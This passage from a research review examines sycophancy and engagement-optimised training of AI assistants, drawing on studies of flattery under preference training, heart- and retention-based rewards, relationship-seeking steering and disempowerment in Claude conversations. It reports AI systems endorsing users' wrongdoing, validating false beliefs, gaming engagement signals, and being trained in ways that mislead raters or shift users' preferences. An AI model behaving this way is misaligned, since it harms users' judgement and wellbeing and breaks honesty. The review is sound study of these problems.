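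Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude was less sycophantic than other models because Anthropic trained it on written principles, which mostly state what a model must not do. But in the test that challenged correct answers, Claude 1.3 gave way more often than any other model. Written principles can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, the model wrote that the judge should favour answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

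The researchers then trained a small language model on 20 such values, selected as likely to cause trouble. For all 20, inappropriate agreement was higher with instructions that emphasised the value than with instructions that emphasised its opposite, though the average difference was small (39.9% against 36.9%).

Flattery can also arise when the preferred answers in the training data are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with public training data. Direct preference optimisation made the model more likely to abandon a correct answer after a user challenged it, raising the rate from 12% to 32%. Yet in training pairs where only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

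The cause seems to be the source of the answers. In about half of the data, a large language model had written every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The trained model had apparently learned a general difference between the two models, including a tendency that almost none of the examples showed.

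This is compatible with the amplification formula, which applies to whatever reward a model has learned. But it means developers can't always find the source of flattery by looking for flattering answers that raters preferred. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the examples that a standard method linked most closely to the behaviour, and the model remained about as sycophantic as before.

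## How people respond as an AI is made more engaging or flattering

Premise 4 is that people keep responding as an AI becomes more engaging or flattering. A rater's choice between two comments on a poem can't test this, because it shows only that she preferred the warmer comment, not how she would react to a much warmer one or to the same warmth every day for a month. Better evidence comes from companies that improved chatbots using records of users' behaviour and then measured what users did, and from trials in which researchers controlled how warm or flattering an AI was.

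### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to make these characters more engaging without paying annotators. The team trained a reward model on the app's own records, labelling a reply engaging if the user kept talking and unengaging if the conversation ended there. The chatbot, a small open model fine-tuned on novels, generated four candidates for each reply, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-4).

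The team compared this with the same chatbot without a reward model. The paper's abstract reports an increase in average conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest increase in its results is 54%, and part of that came from a better underlying chatbot. The team measured retention by following groups of at least 10,000 new users for a month. With the most successful reward model, the share who used the app on the thirtieth day was 30% higher.

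Compared with picking the best of four replies, picking the best of eight made conversations 6.9% longer, and picking the best of 16 made them 13.6% longer. If rewards are normally distributed, these changes raise the average reward by 0.39 and 0.74 standard deviations, so the increase in length was almost proportional to the increase in reward. Premise 4 predicts this pattern, but the test covered a short range and started from a chatbot that was weak by later standards.

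The team also tried several targets for the reward model. The table shows how each one changed average conversation length and the share of users who came back on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. A cliffhanger may keep a user typing tonight whether or not she returns next month, and a few irritating replies may drive her away for good.

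Users could also rate replies from one to four stars, and 84% of ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, but one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the ones people liked best.

### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about one reply in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model to a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. The model scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that had not 85% of the time.

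The researchers first checked the reward model on ten earlier versions of the assistant. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to get more hearts, so the check couldn't show whether the correlation would hold for a version that was.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. For all three, they gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3, and they set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

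| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The link persisted. On a fixed set of prompts, the reward model's average prediction rose by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one. The actual increases were smaller, but the live test's margins of error are wide enough to account for the difference. Users still responded at the highest weight the team tried, but the rate remained low, at about 1.3 hearts per 1,000 messages.

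Replies changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The most obvious side effect was that the assistant tended to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. When one user simply greeted the assistant, a trained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day.

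However, these farewells explain little of the increase. At the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If such replies still earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by only about 2%, so the other 26 points must have had another cause.

The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship, where users had already given the most hearts. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone. A user who wants comfort after a magazine rejects her poem may respond strongly to more warmth, but someone asking what a villanelle is has less reason to.

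### When measures of engagement conflict

Chai's labels count the last reply in a conversation as unengaging, so a reward model fitted to them would learn to give goodbyes low scores, whereas Meta's reward model learned to favour them. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which is unlikely to make conversations longer.

Training an assistant to earn more hearts may not make users more likely to return. Han and colleagues found that users whose rate of giving hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. But people who already like an assistant may both give more hearts and return more often. The live test of the trained versions measured hearts, so it can't show whether the training improved retention.

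The length and frequency of visits can conflict. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019. They measured exchanges per session and sessions per week separately, counting a new session after a 30-minute gap. A poet who asks about one line each morning and gets a good answer at once has short, frequent sessions. If the assistant became vaguer, her sessions might get longer because she would have to ask again.

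Averages can also rise because less engaged people leave. About a quarter of the people who talked to Zo tried it briefly and didn't continue. Suppose everyone has one session, in which these people exchange two messages and the rest exchange 20. The average is 15.5 messages per session. If a change to the chatbot puts off everyone in the first group, the average rises 29%, to 20, even though nobody is more engaged.

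### A month with different doses of warmth

Product tests rarely show what happens when a trait becomes too strong, because companies don't want to drive users away. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied, over a wide range, how strongly an AI behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They followed people's reactions for four weeks.

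A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They varied the strength of its effect by multiplying the vector by different numbers. With a multiplier of 0, the model behaved as usual. With positive multipliers, it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed interest in the user's life. With negative multipliers, it was cold and formal.

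In a preliminary study, 297 people found the AI steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering dose rose, and its answers still coherent. Participants also can't undo steering by asking the AI to behave differently as easily as they could with written instructions. The model didn't learn from participants' reactions, so the trials test premise 4 separately from any problem with reward models or training.

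The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half debated government policy. Separately, half of all participants had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey roughly a month later.

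The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative doses in the main trial. Differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
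| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People rated the AI most engaging and likeable at the moderate dose of 0.5, and gave lower ratings at 1. Their sadness when conversations ended, their tendency to see the AI as a friend and their interest in future AI companionship followed a similar curve. Because Kirk and colleagues tested only five doses, the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. They suggest that extreme warmth from a machine may be unsettling in the way that almost-human robots are.

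The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Participants at the highest dose may therefore have disliked the flattery, the simulated emotion, the claims of a personal life, or all three.

Current assistants seem to be approaching the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28.

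The advantage of warmth also shrank with exposure. In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking AI fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding one rose by 0.19. Emotional conversations also started out more engaging than political ones but showed no overall advantage across the month. Ratings of the AI's helpfulness didn't change much with the dose of relationship-seeking or, at a given dose, with time.

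People didn't become less attached over the month, even though they felt less understood by the AI. Their sadness when each week's conversations ended increased at every dose, and faster with the relationship-seeking AI. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

To check these answers against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent accepted, with the highest rate at the moderate dose. Participants' odds of accepting were twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

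Kirk and colleagues also estimated separate trends for each person. Over time, about 45% of participants liked the AI more and felt sadder to leave it, while another 23% liked it less but felt sadder to leave it. For this second group, a developer would draw opposite conclusions about whether the AI had become more engaging from the falling ratings and the growing wish to continue. Despite the attachment, a month with relationship-seeking AI brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

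### When people mind flattery

Many people prefer a flattering AI when they want personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people each discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One version supported their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the supportive version. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

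*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that people trusted a sycophantic model more, rating both its ability and its integrity higher. But Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found the opposite. Participants first had to use a language model and could then choose whether to continue. Those who had used a sycophantic version reported trusting it less, and relied on it less, than those who had used the standard one.

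One possible reason is that Carro's participants could verify the model's answers. If an assistant agrees with a poet who is wrong about whether Plath wrote a line, it will seem unreliable once she looks the line up. She has no similar way to check its answer if it agrees that she was right to send an angry email to a magazine.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) proposes that when an AI adapts its opinions to the user's, the agreement feels supportive because it doesn't threaten her freedom to think as she likes, but it may also seem insincere. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found both reactions in online discussions among ChatGPT users. Some complained that constant validation made ChatGPT's feedback meaningless, while others said it had helped their mental health. Users reported a loss of trust in about 1.3% of the discussions,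 though people who discuss ChatGPT's flattery online may not be typical users.

People don't necessarily dislike flattery when they notice it. GPT-4o's April 2025 update provoked a public backlash, but in a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants recognised that the sycophantic AI was validating them and still rated it more highly. The trial randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about questionable actions they had taken or were considering. Those with the sycophantic AI consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them.

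Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether approval keeps rising as flattery increases. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The table shows how accurate each version remained on a separate set of factual questions when a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, and how long people talked to it.

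| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Exchanges per discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.57 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 3.38 |
| Mild flattery | 44.7% | 3.41 |
| Strong flattery | 8.7% | 3.28 |

On five-point scales, people rated the version that put accuracy first 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction than the version without special instructions. It may have seemed colder as well as less agreeable, since the instructions changed both. Ratings didn't differ significantly among the other three versions, nor did the number of exchanges among all four. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

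These results are compatible with a curve that rises and then levels off. Ibrahim and colleagues removed approving language from their neutral version, so they compared an AI that hardly flattered with one that flattered heavily. Naveed and Fain's ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on standard tests, and adding more flattery made no clear difference. Kirk and colleagues' results at the highest dose suggest the curve can eventually fall, at least when flattery comes with simulated emotion.

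### Three ceilings

People's responses can stop growing for three reasons, and each limits something different.

Aversion to excess means that people like extreme warmth less than moderate warmth, even at first. Whether this limits training depends on what developers ask raters. If raters choose the comment they prefer, training will settle near the level of warmth people like most. But if they choose the more flattering comment, training can go well past that level. An AI can therefore keep becoming more flattering by an observer's standard after it has stopped becoming more appealing.

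Habituation means the same dose of a behaviour has less effect with repetition. It can occur even at the dose people liked best on the first day. Comparisons of single answers can't detect it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later.

The appeal of flattery may fade more slowly than that of simulated friendship. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks passed, while most other ratings stayed flat or fell a little. Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood over time. The trials differed in country, model, topics and wording, so this comparison is only suggestive, but habituation evidently doesn't affect every appealing trait equally.

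Finite time limits engagement even if people never tire of an AI. Suppose a poet has two free hours every evening and spends 30 minutes of that time with an assistant. If her choice between the assistant and everything else follows the Bradley–Terry formula, each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of her choosing the assistant by e (about 2.72).

| Increase in the assistant's reward | Minutes per evening |
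|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 57 |
| 2 | 85 |
| 3 | 104 |
| 5 | 118 |

The first two points add 55 minutes and the next three add 33. Her time with the assistant can't exceed 120 minutes unless she gives up sleep or work, and even then it can't exceed 24 hours a day. Developers can increase total use by attracting more people, but the number of people they can attract is also limited.

The controlled trials couldn't measure this ceiling. Kirk and colleagues fixed conversations at five to ten minutes, Ibrahim and colleagues set the number of sessions, and Naveed and Fain allowed at most seven exchanges. Chai's experiments only hint that time matters to users. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

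People's finite time limits how much they use an assistant, but it doesn't limit how much they like its answers. Even after the poet has no more free time to spend, she may keep preferring each new version's comments to the last version's, in which case premise 4 would still hold for perceived interestingness.

### Matching the dose to the user

A defender of premise 4 can reply that people's dislike of excessive flattery or engaging behaviour is a problem only when everyone gets the same amount. In principle, a system that found the best amount for each user would never give anyone too much.

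Suppose half of users like a dose of 0.2 best and half like 0.8 best, and that each user's rating is 80 − 100 × (dose − best dose)². Giving everyone a dose of 0.5 results in an average rating of 71, while giving each user their best dose results in 80. Personalisation avoids the lower ratings caused by too much or too little, but the highest possible rating is still 80. To raise ratings further, developers would have to improve something else, such as how perceptive the comments are.

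Kirk and colleagues used a survey before the trials to sort participants into sceptics (44%) and enthusiasts (56%), according to their views on humanlike AI. An average peak at 0.5 could therefore hide different peaks for different people, though the main results don't give a separate best dose for each group.

Finding a particular user's best dose could take a long time. If her ratings varied between conversations for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the system would need nearly 80 conversations at each of two doses to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference. Data from similar users would help, but her tastes might change before the system had enough data.

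Changing the dose works less well against habituation than against aversion. A system could become less warm as a user tired of warmth, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial the warm AI was still ahead after 20 sessions. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold AI would have caught up at around the 32nd session. A system that became colder at that point would avoid falling behind, but it wouldn't restore the pleasure of the first conversation. Varying the jokes, subjects and style might slow habituation more effectively than changing the dose, but none of these trials tested that.

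Personalisation cannot increase the time a user has available. In the example above, finding the poet's best dose might raise the assistant's reward by two points and take another 55 minutes of her evening, but no dose could take more than the two hours she has. If several companies each find her best dose, they will also compete for the same two hours.

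## When engagement and approval part from the user's benefit

None of the four premises is about benefit, so all of them could be true of an assistant that made its users' lives worse. To tell whether an assistant does this, we need to distinguish engagement, approval, later endorsement and benefit. Approval is how favourably a user judges an answer when she reads it. Later endorsement is what she thinks of the answer, or of the time she spent, after reflecting and seeing some of the consequences.

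### Two test cases

Suppose the poet can't work out why the ninth line of her sonnet doesn't scan. One assistant finds the extra syllable and fixes the line in three turns. Another takes twelve turns to fix it, asking several questions and offering partial fixes first. She would give either assistant four stars.

The slower assistant looks four times as good when measured by engagement. The two assistants tie on approval because she rates the help she got without knowing that quicker help was possible. If she later saw both conversations side by side, she would probably prefer the shorter one, which left her more of the evening for writing. But if the extra questions taught her to hear where the stresses fall, the slower assistant may have helped her more, and she might not realise this until she writes her next sonnet.

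Suppose another user describes a mole that has changed shape and says she is sure it's nothing. One assistant tells her to have a doctor look at it this week, and the other agrees with her. She will probably like the reassuring answer more. The warning could raise or lower engagement, since a frightened user might ask twenty more questions or close the app.

She will be grateful for the warning if the doctor finds that the mole is malignant, but if it is harmless, she may remember only an anxious week. The advice was equally good either way, because nobody could have known the result when she asked.

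### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how engagement can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely have assumed that the guest wanted more.

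Their model splits a user into two decision-makers, impulse and reflection. Impulse reacts to the latest item, and if that item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Reflection decides whether to open the app, and takes over again whenever an item doesn't appeal to impulse. The researchers had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the same reasoning works if each item is one exchange with an assistant.

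The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an exchange to the user's reflective side, while she still has something to gain.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing with that time.
- q is the chance, after each exchange, that she still has something to gain from another.
- p is the chance that impulse carries her on to the next exchange.

She has something to gain from 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average. After that she would like to leave, but she can't do so until impulse lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average. Each exchange in the first stretch is worth v − W to her, and each one in the second costs her W. This gives:

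average exchanges = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, she foresees this and stays away.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1, and she has something to gain from five exchanges on average. Her conversations could get longer because impulse gets stronger (higher p) or because the assistant has more to offer her (higher q). The table shows the net value in each case.

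| Average exchanges | Net value if impulse adds the extra exchanges | Net value if the assistant has more to offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 9 | 6 | 18 |
| 14 | 1 | 28 |
| 15 | 0 | 30 |

A developer who records only conversation length sees the same improvement in both columns. If impulse is any stronger than in the last row, the user abruptly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the strength of impulse varies, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

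A stronger pull isn't always bad, because compelling exchanges may also be more worthwhile. If v rose steadily from 3 to 4 as p rose from 0 to 1, the net value would rise from 10 to a peak of 11.5 at a p of about 0.55, then fall.

Engagement can also be misleading when the user isn't acting on impulse. Suppose fixing the sonnet is worth 24 points to the poet, and each turn takes time she values at one point. The three-turn assistant leaves her 21 points better off, and the twelve-turn assistant leaves her only 12 points better off. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

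### When engagement is a good guide

In this model, the most engaging version of a service can differ from the one that is best for the user for only two reasons. Either it has a stronger pull on impulse, or it keeps her interested for longer while giving her less value per exchange. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit when no version has much pull and every version gives about the same value per exchange.

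Kleinberg and colleagues put a number on this. If p is never above a, and v is always within b of some typical value v₀, then choosing the most engaging version costs the user at most:

2b × T + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

Here T is the average number of exchanges with the version that is best for her. With a typical value of 3, a spread of 0.1, a maximum pull of 0.05 and five exchanges, she loses at most 1.2 points out of about 10. If the maximum pull is 0.5, she could lose up to 4.1.

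A rhyming dictionary would probably meet both conditions. Few people look up rhymes on impulse, and each lookup is about as useful as the next, so a dictionary that poets use more is probably helping them more. An AI companion that chats about anything at any hour is less likely to meet the conditions.

In the model, a stronger pull and better content both lengthen visits, but a stronger pull drives some people away while better content attracts more. Changes in the number of users may therefore help tell the two kinds of growth apart. Most new versions of Meta's AI characters increased both how much each person used them and how many people did, which is consistent with better content.

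But this inference holds only if users know how a visit will turn out. Someone who always expects to stay for ten minutes but stays for an hour may keep returning to an app that does them more harm than good. The model also leaves out habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues mention as a subject for future work. And because the model is purely theoretical, it doesn't show how often engagement and value diverge in practice. The researchers do cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier.

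### Advice about quarrels

For approval, there is direct experimental evidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and five colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested how often AI systems endorse what people have done and how that endorsement affects people's judgement.

The team gave three sets of prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and the makers of Qwen. The first set had 3,027 general requests for personal advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, all from users the forum had judged to be at fault. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the user's conduct in response to 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the statements about harmful acts.

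The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the press, *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also describes a relative increase, but the Mountain View Voice (2026) reported that the models affirmed users in around half of the cases where humans did not.

The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because Stanford Report (2026) describes it as an average over the general advice requests and the Reddit posts. The human rate on the Reddit posts was 0% by construction, so a relative increase there would be undefined. The gaps are 48 points for general advice and 51 for the Reddit posts, which average to about 49. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the general advice requests, so the models must have done so in about 87%, more than twice as often. A relative increase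 of 48% would have put the models at only 58%.

To measure the effects on people, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an endorsing or disapproving AI for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the endorsing replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

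| Measure | Imagined quarrels (two experiments) | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality, and those who received them were about 13% more willing to return to the AI for similar advice.

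The effect on people's judgement didn't depend on whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, or on whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect. Participants often described the endorsing AI as objective, fair or honest, even though it was only repeating their own view.

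The experiments had no neutral AI, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement making people more certain and how much from disapproval making them less certain. The endorsing replies moved people away from the forum's verdict in the imagined quarrels, but nobody established who was at fault in the real ones, so some of those participants may have been right not to back down. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, and didn't find out whether anyone later apologised or whether an apology would have made that person's life better.

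### Ratings of risky conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use, analysing about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They asked how often a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. Because transcripts seldom show what a person values or does next, they mostly measured the potential for such outcomes, which they call disempowerment potential.

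A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated three kinds of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI validates a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
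| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user relies on the AI's moral judgement throughout |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

To check the model's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations by hand. The model's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The model could therefore separate severe cases from harmless ones fairly well, but it often confused neighbouring levels.

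Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic's summary gives as roughly 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software.

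The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

Some conversations also contained signs that the damage had already happened. The share of thumbs-up was again above average when a user had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted against her values, often because she had realised her mistake. For example, some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then returned to say that they regretted it instantly.

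These ratings don't prove that people like the distortion itself. A user may be grateful for the comfort in a long conversation about her divorce and not care that the AI also called her husband a narcissist. The researchers can't tell how users would have rated more careful answers, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. But if users had noticed and disliked these problems, their ratings should have been lower.

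A reward model fitted to such clicks could learn to favour these conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a different reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and used the reward model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Choosing among more answers did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. A broader reward can evidently avoid most of the bias in users' clicks, though this one did not correct the policy's existing tendency to give such replies.

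### Where the measures agree

What users approve of still tends to benefit them when they can check an answer and will soon have to live with the result. A programmer who likes a piece of code will change her mind if it crashes. Software made up about 40% of the conversations in the Claude study, and very few of these had any worrying potential.

Raters' preferences are often sensible, since raters favour truthful answers as well as agreeable ones, and much of the agreement they reward is justified. Engagement can also be a reasonable guide, especially if developers track whether users come back as well as how long they stay.

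Anthropic describes most of the conversations in the Claude study as "straightforwardly helpful and productive". Anthropic is judging its own product, and a conversation could waste the user's time without leaving warning signs in the transcript. But the description fits everyday experience, since most people who ask for a recipe or a formula want one and get some use out of it.

Long-term welfare is much harder to measure. Neither the *Science* experiments nor the Claude study followed people long enough to see whether their lives got better or worse. Kirk and colleagues' month-long randomised trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained AI use, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite a second randomised trial with the same result. Kirk and colleagues' participants still grew more attached to the AI, so a growing wish to continue using it is poor evidence that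 doing so benefits people.

Engagement and approval are most likely to mislead in conversations about personal matters, because the user can't check the answer and its effects come late. Flattery is also most welcome in these conversations.

### The charge of paternalism

Developers could respond by giving less weight to what users choose. Critics can call this paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. The poet is an adult who knows that she has had a bad day and would like a kind word about her poem, and the developers have never met her. If they discount her thumbs-up because they think criticism would be better for her, they replace her idea of a good life with their own.

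Sharma, McCain and colleagues take this worry seriously, although they criticise training on short-term approval. They think people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for a user's can disempower that user, even when the aim is to help. They also accept that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Deferring can be harmless, as when a patient follows her doctor's advice.

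The usual reply is that developers should be guided by the user's later judgement rather than their own. A user who regrets sending a message Claude drafted is judging by her own values. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise treat the preferences of a person's reflective side as her actual preferences.

Another reply is that people who prefer a flattering AI often don't know what they are choosing. Many participants in the *Science* experiments thought the endorsing AI was objective. If the poet wants an honest opinion and mistakes praise for one, then an assistant that stops flattering her gives her what she asked for. Honest criticism also doesn't take away any of her options, since she can still send the poem to a magazine. If she asks for encouragement and knows she is getting it, this reply doesn't apply and the objection seems right.

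Judging conversations only by whether users later endorse them would miss some harm, because some people never come to regret a harmful conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found about 50 conversations with users who had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs with the AI's support. Many had apparently acted on these beliefs, for instance by ending relationships, and most still held them.

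Ratings given after the outcome is known can also reward bad advice that happened to turn out well. Suppose one in twenty changing moles is malignant, and an assistant reassures everyone who asks about one. The 95% whose moles are harmless will eventually learn this, and may think well of the assistant. Even a year later, ratings could favour it over an assistant that sent everyone to a doctor, although the reassuring assistant left one user in twenty with an untreated cancer.

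A person's reflective side isn't always wiser than her impulses. On Monday morning the poet may regret a Sunday evening of idle conversation that did her good. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that reflection is right, which is reasonable for someone who can't stop eating chips but less so for someone who feels guilty about every hour of rest.

Developers also have to train an assistant before its users can look back on it, so they must predict what each user will endorse. Paternalists justify their decisions with the same kind of prediction. Records of what earlier users came to regret would make the prediction better informed, but those users may have had different values. An assistant that has praised the poet's work every day for a year may also have changed her idea of a good poem, which would change the judgement the developers hoped to rely on.

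## When training changes or misleads the people who give the feedback

Changing a user's idea of a good poem is one of three ways in which training can raise a rating without producing a better answer:

1. Misleading the rater. The answer looks better than it is. For example, a comment on a poem cites a rule of metre that doesn't exist, and the poet is impressed because she can't tell.
2. Treating susceptible users differently. The assistant gives most people sound answers but gives harmful ones to the few who reward them. It might tell most poets the truth, and tell one very trusting poet to leave her job and write full time.
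3. Changing what the user wants. The assistant shifts her taste towards answers that are easier to provide, then provides them.

### Selection without intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training, and an intent if it reasons or plans about how the behaviour will serve some objective. Whether the person notices the influence and whether it harms her are separate questions.

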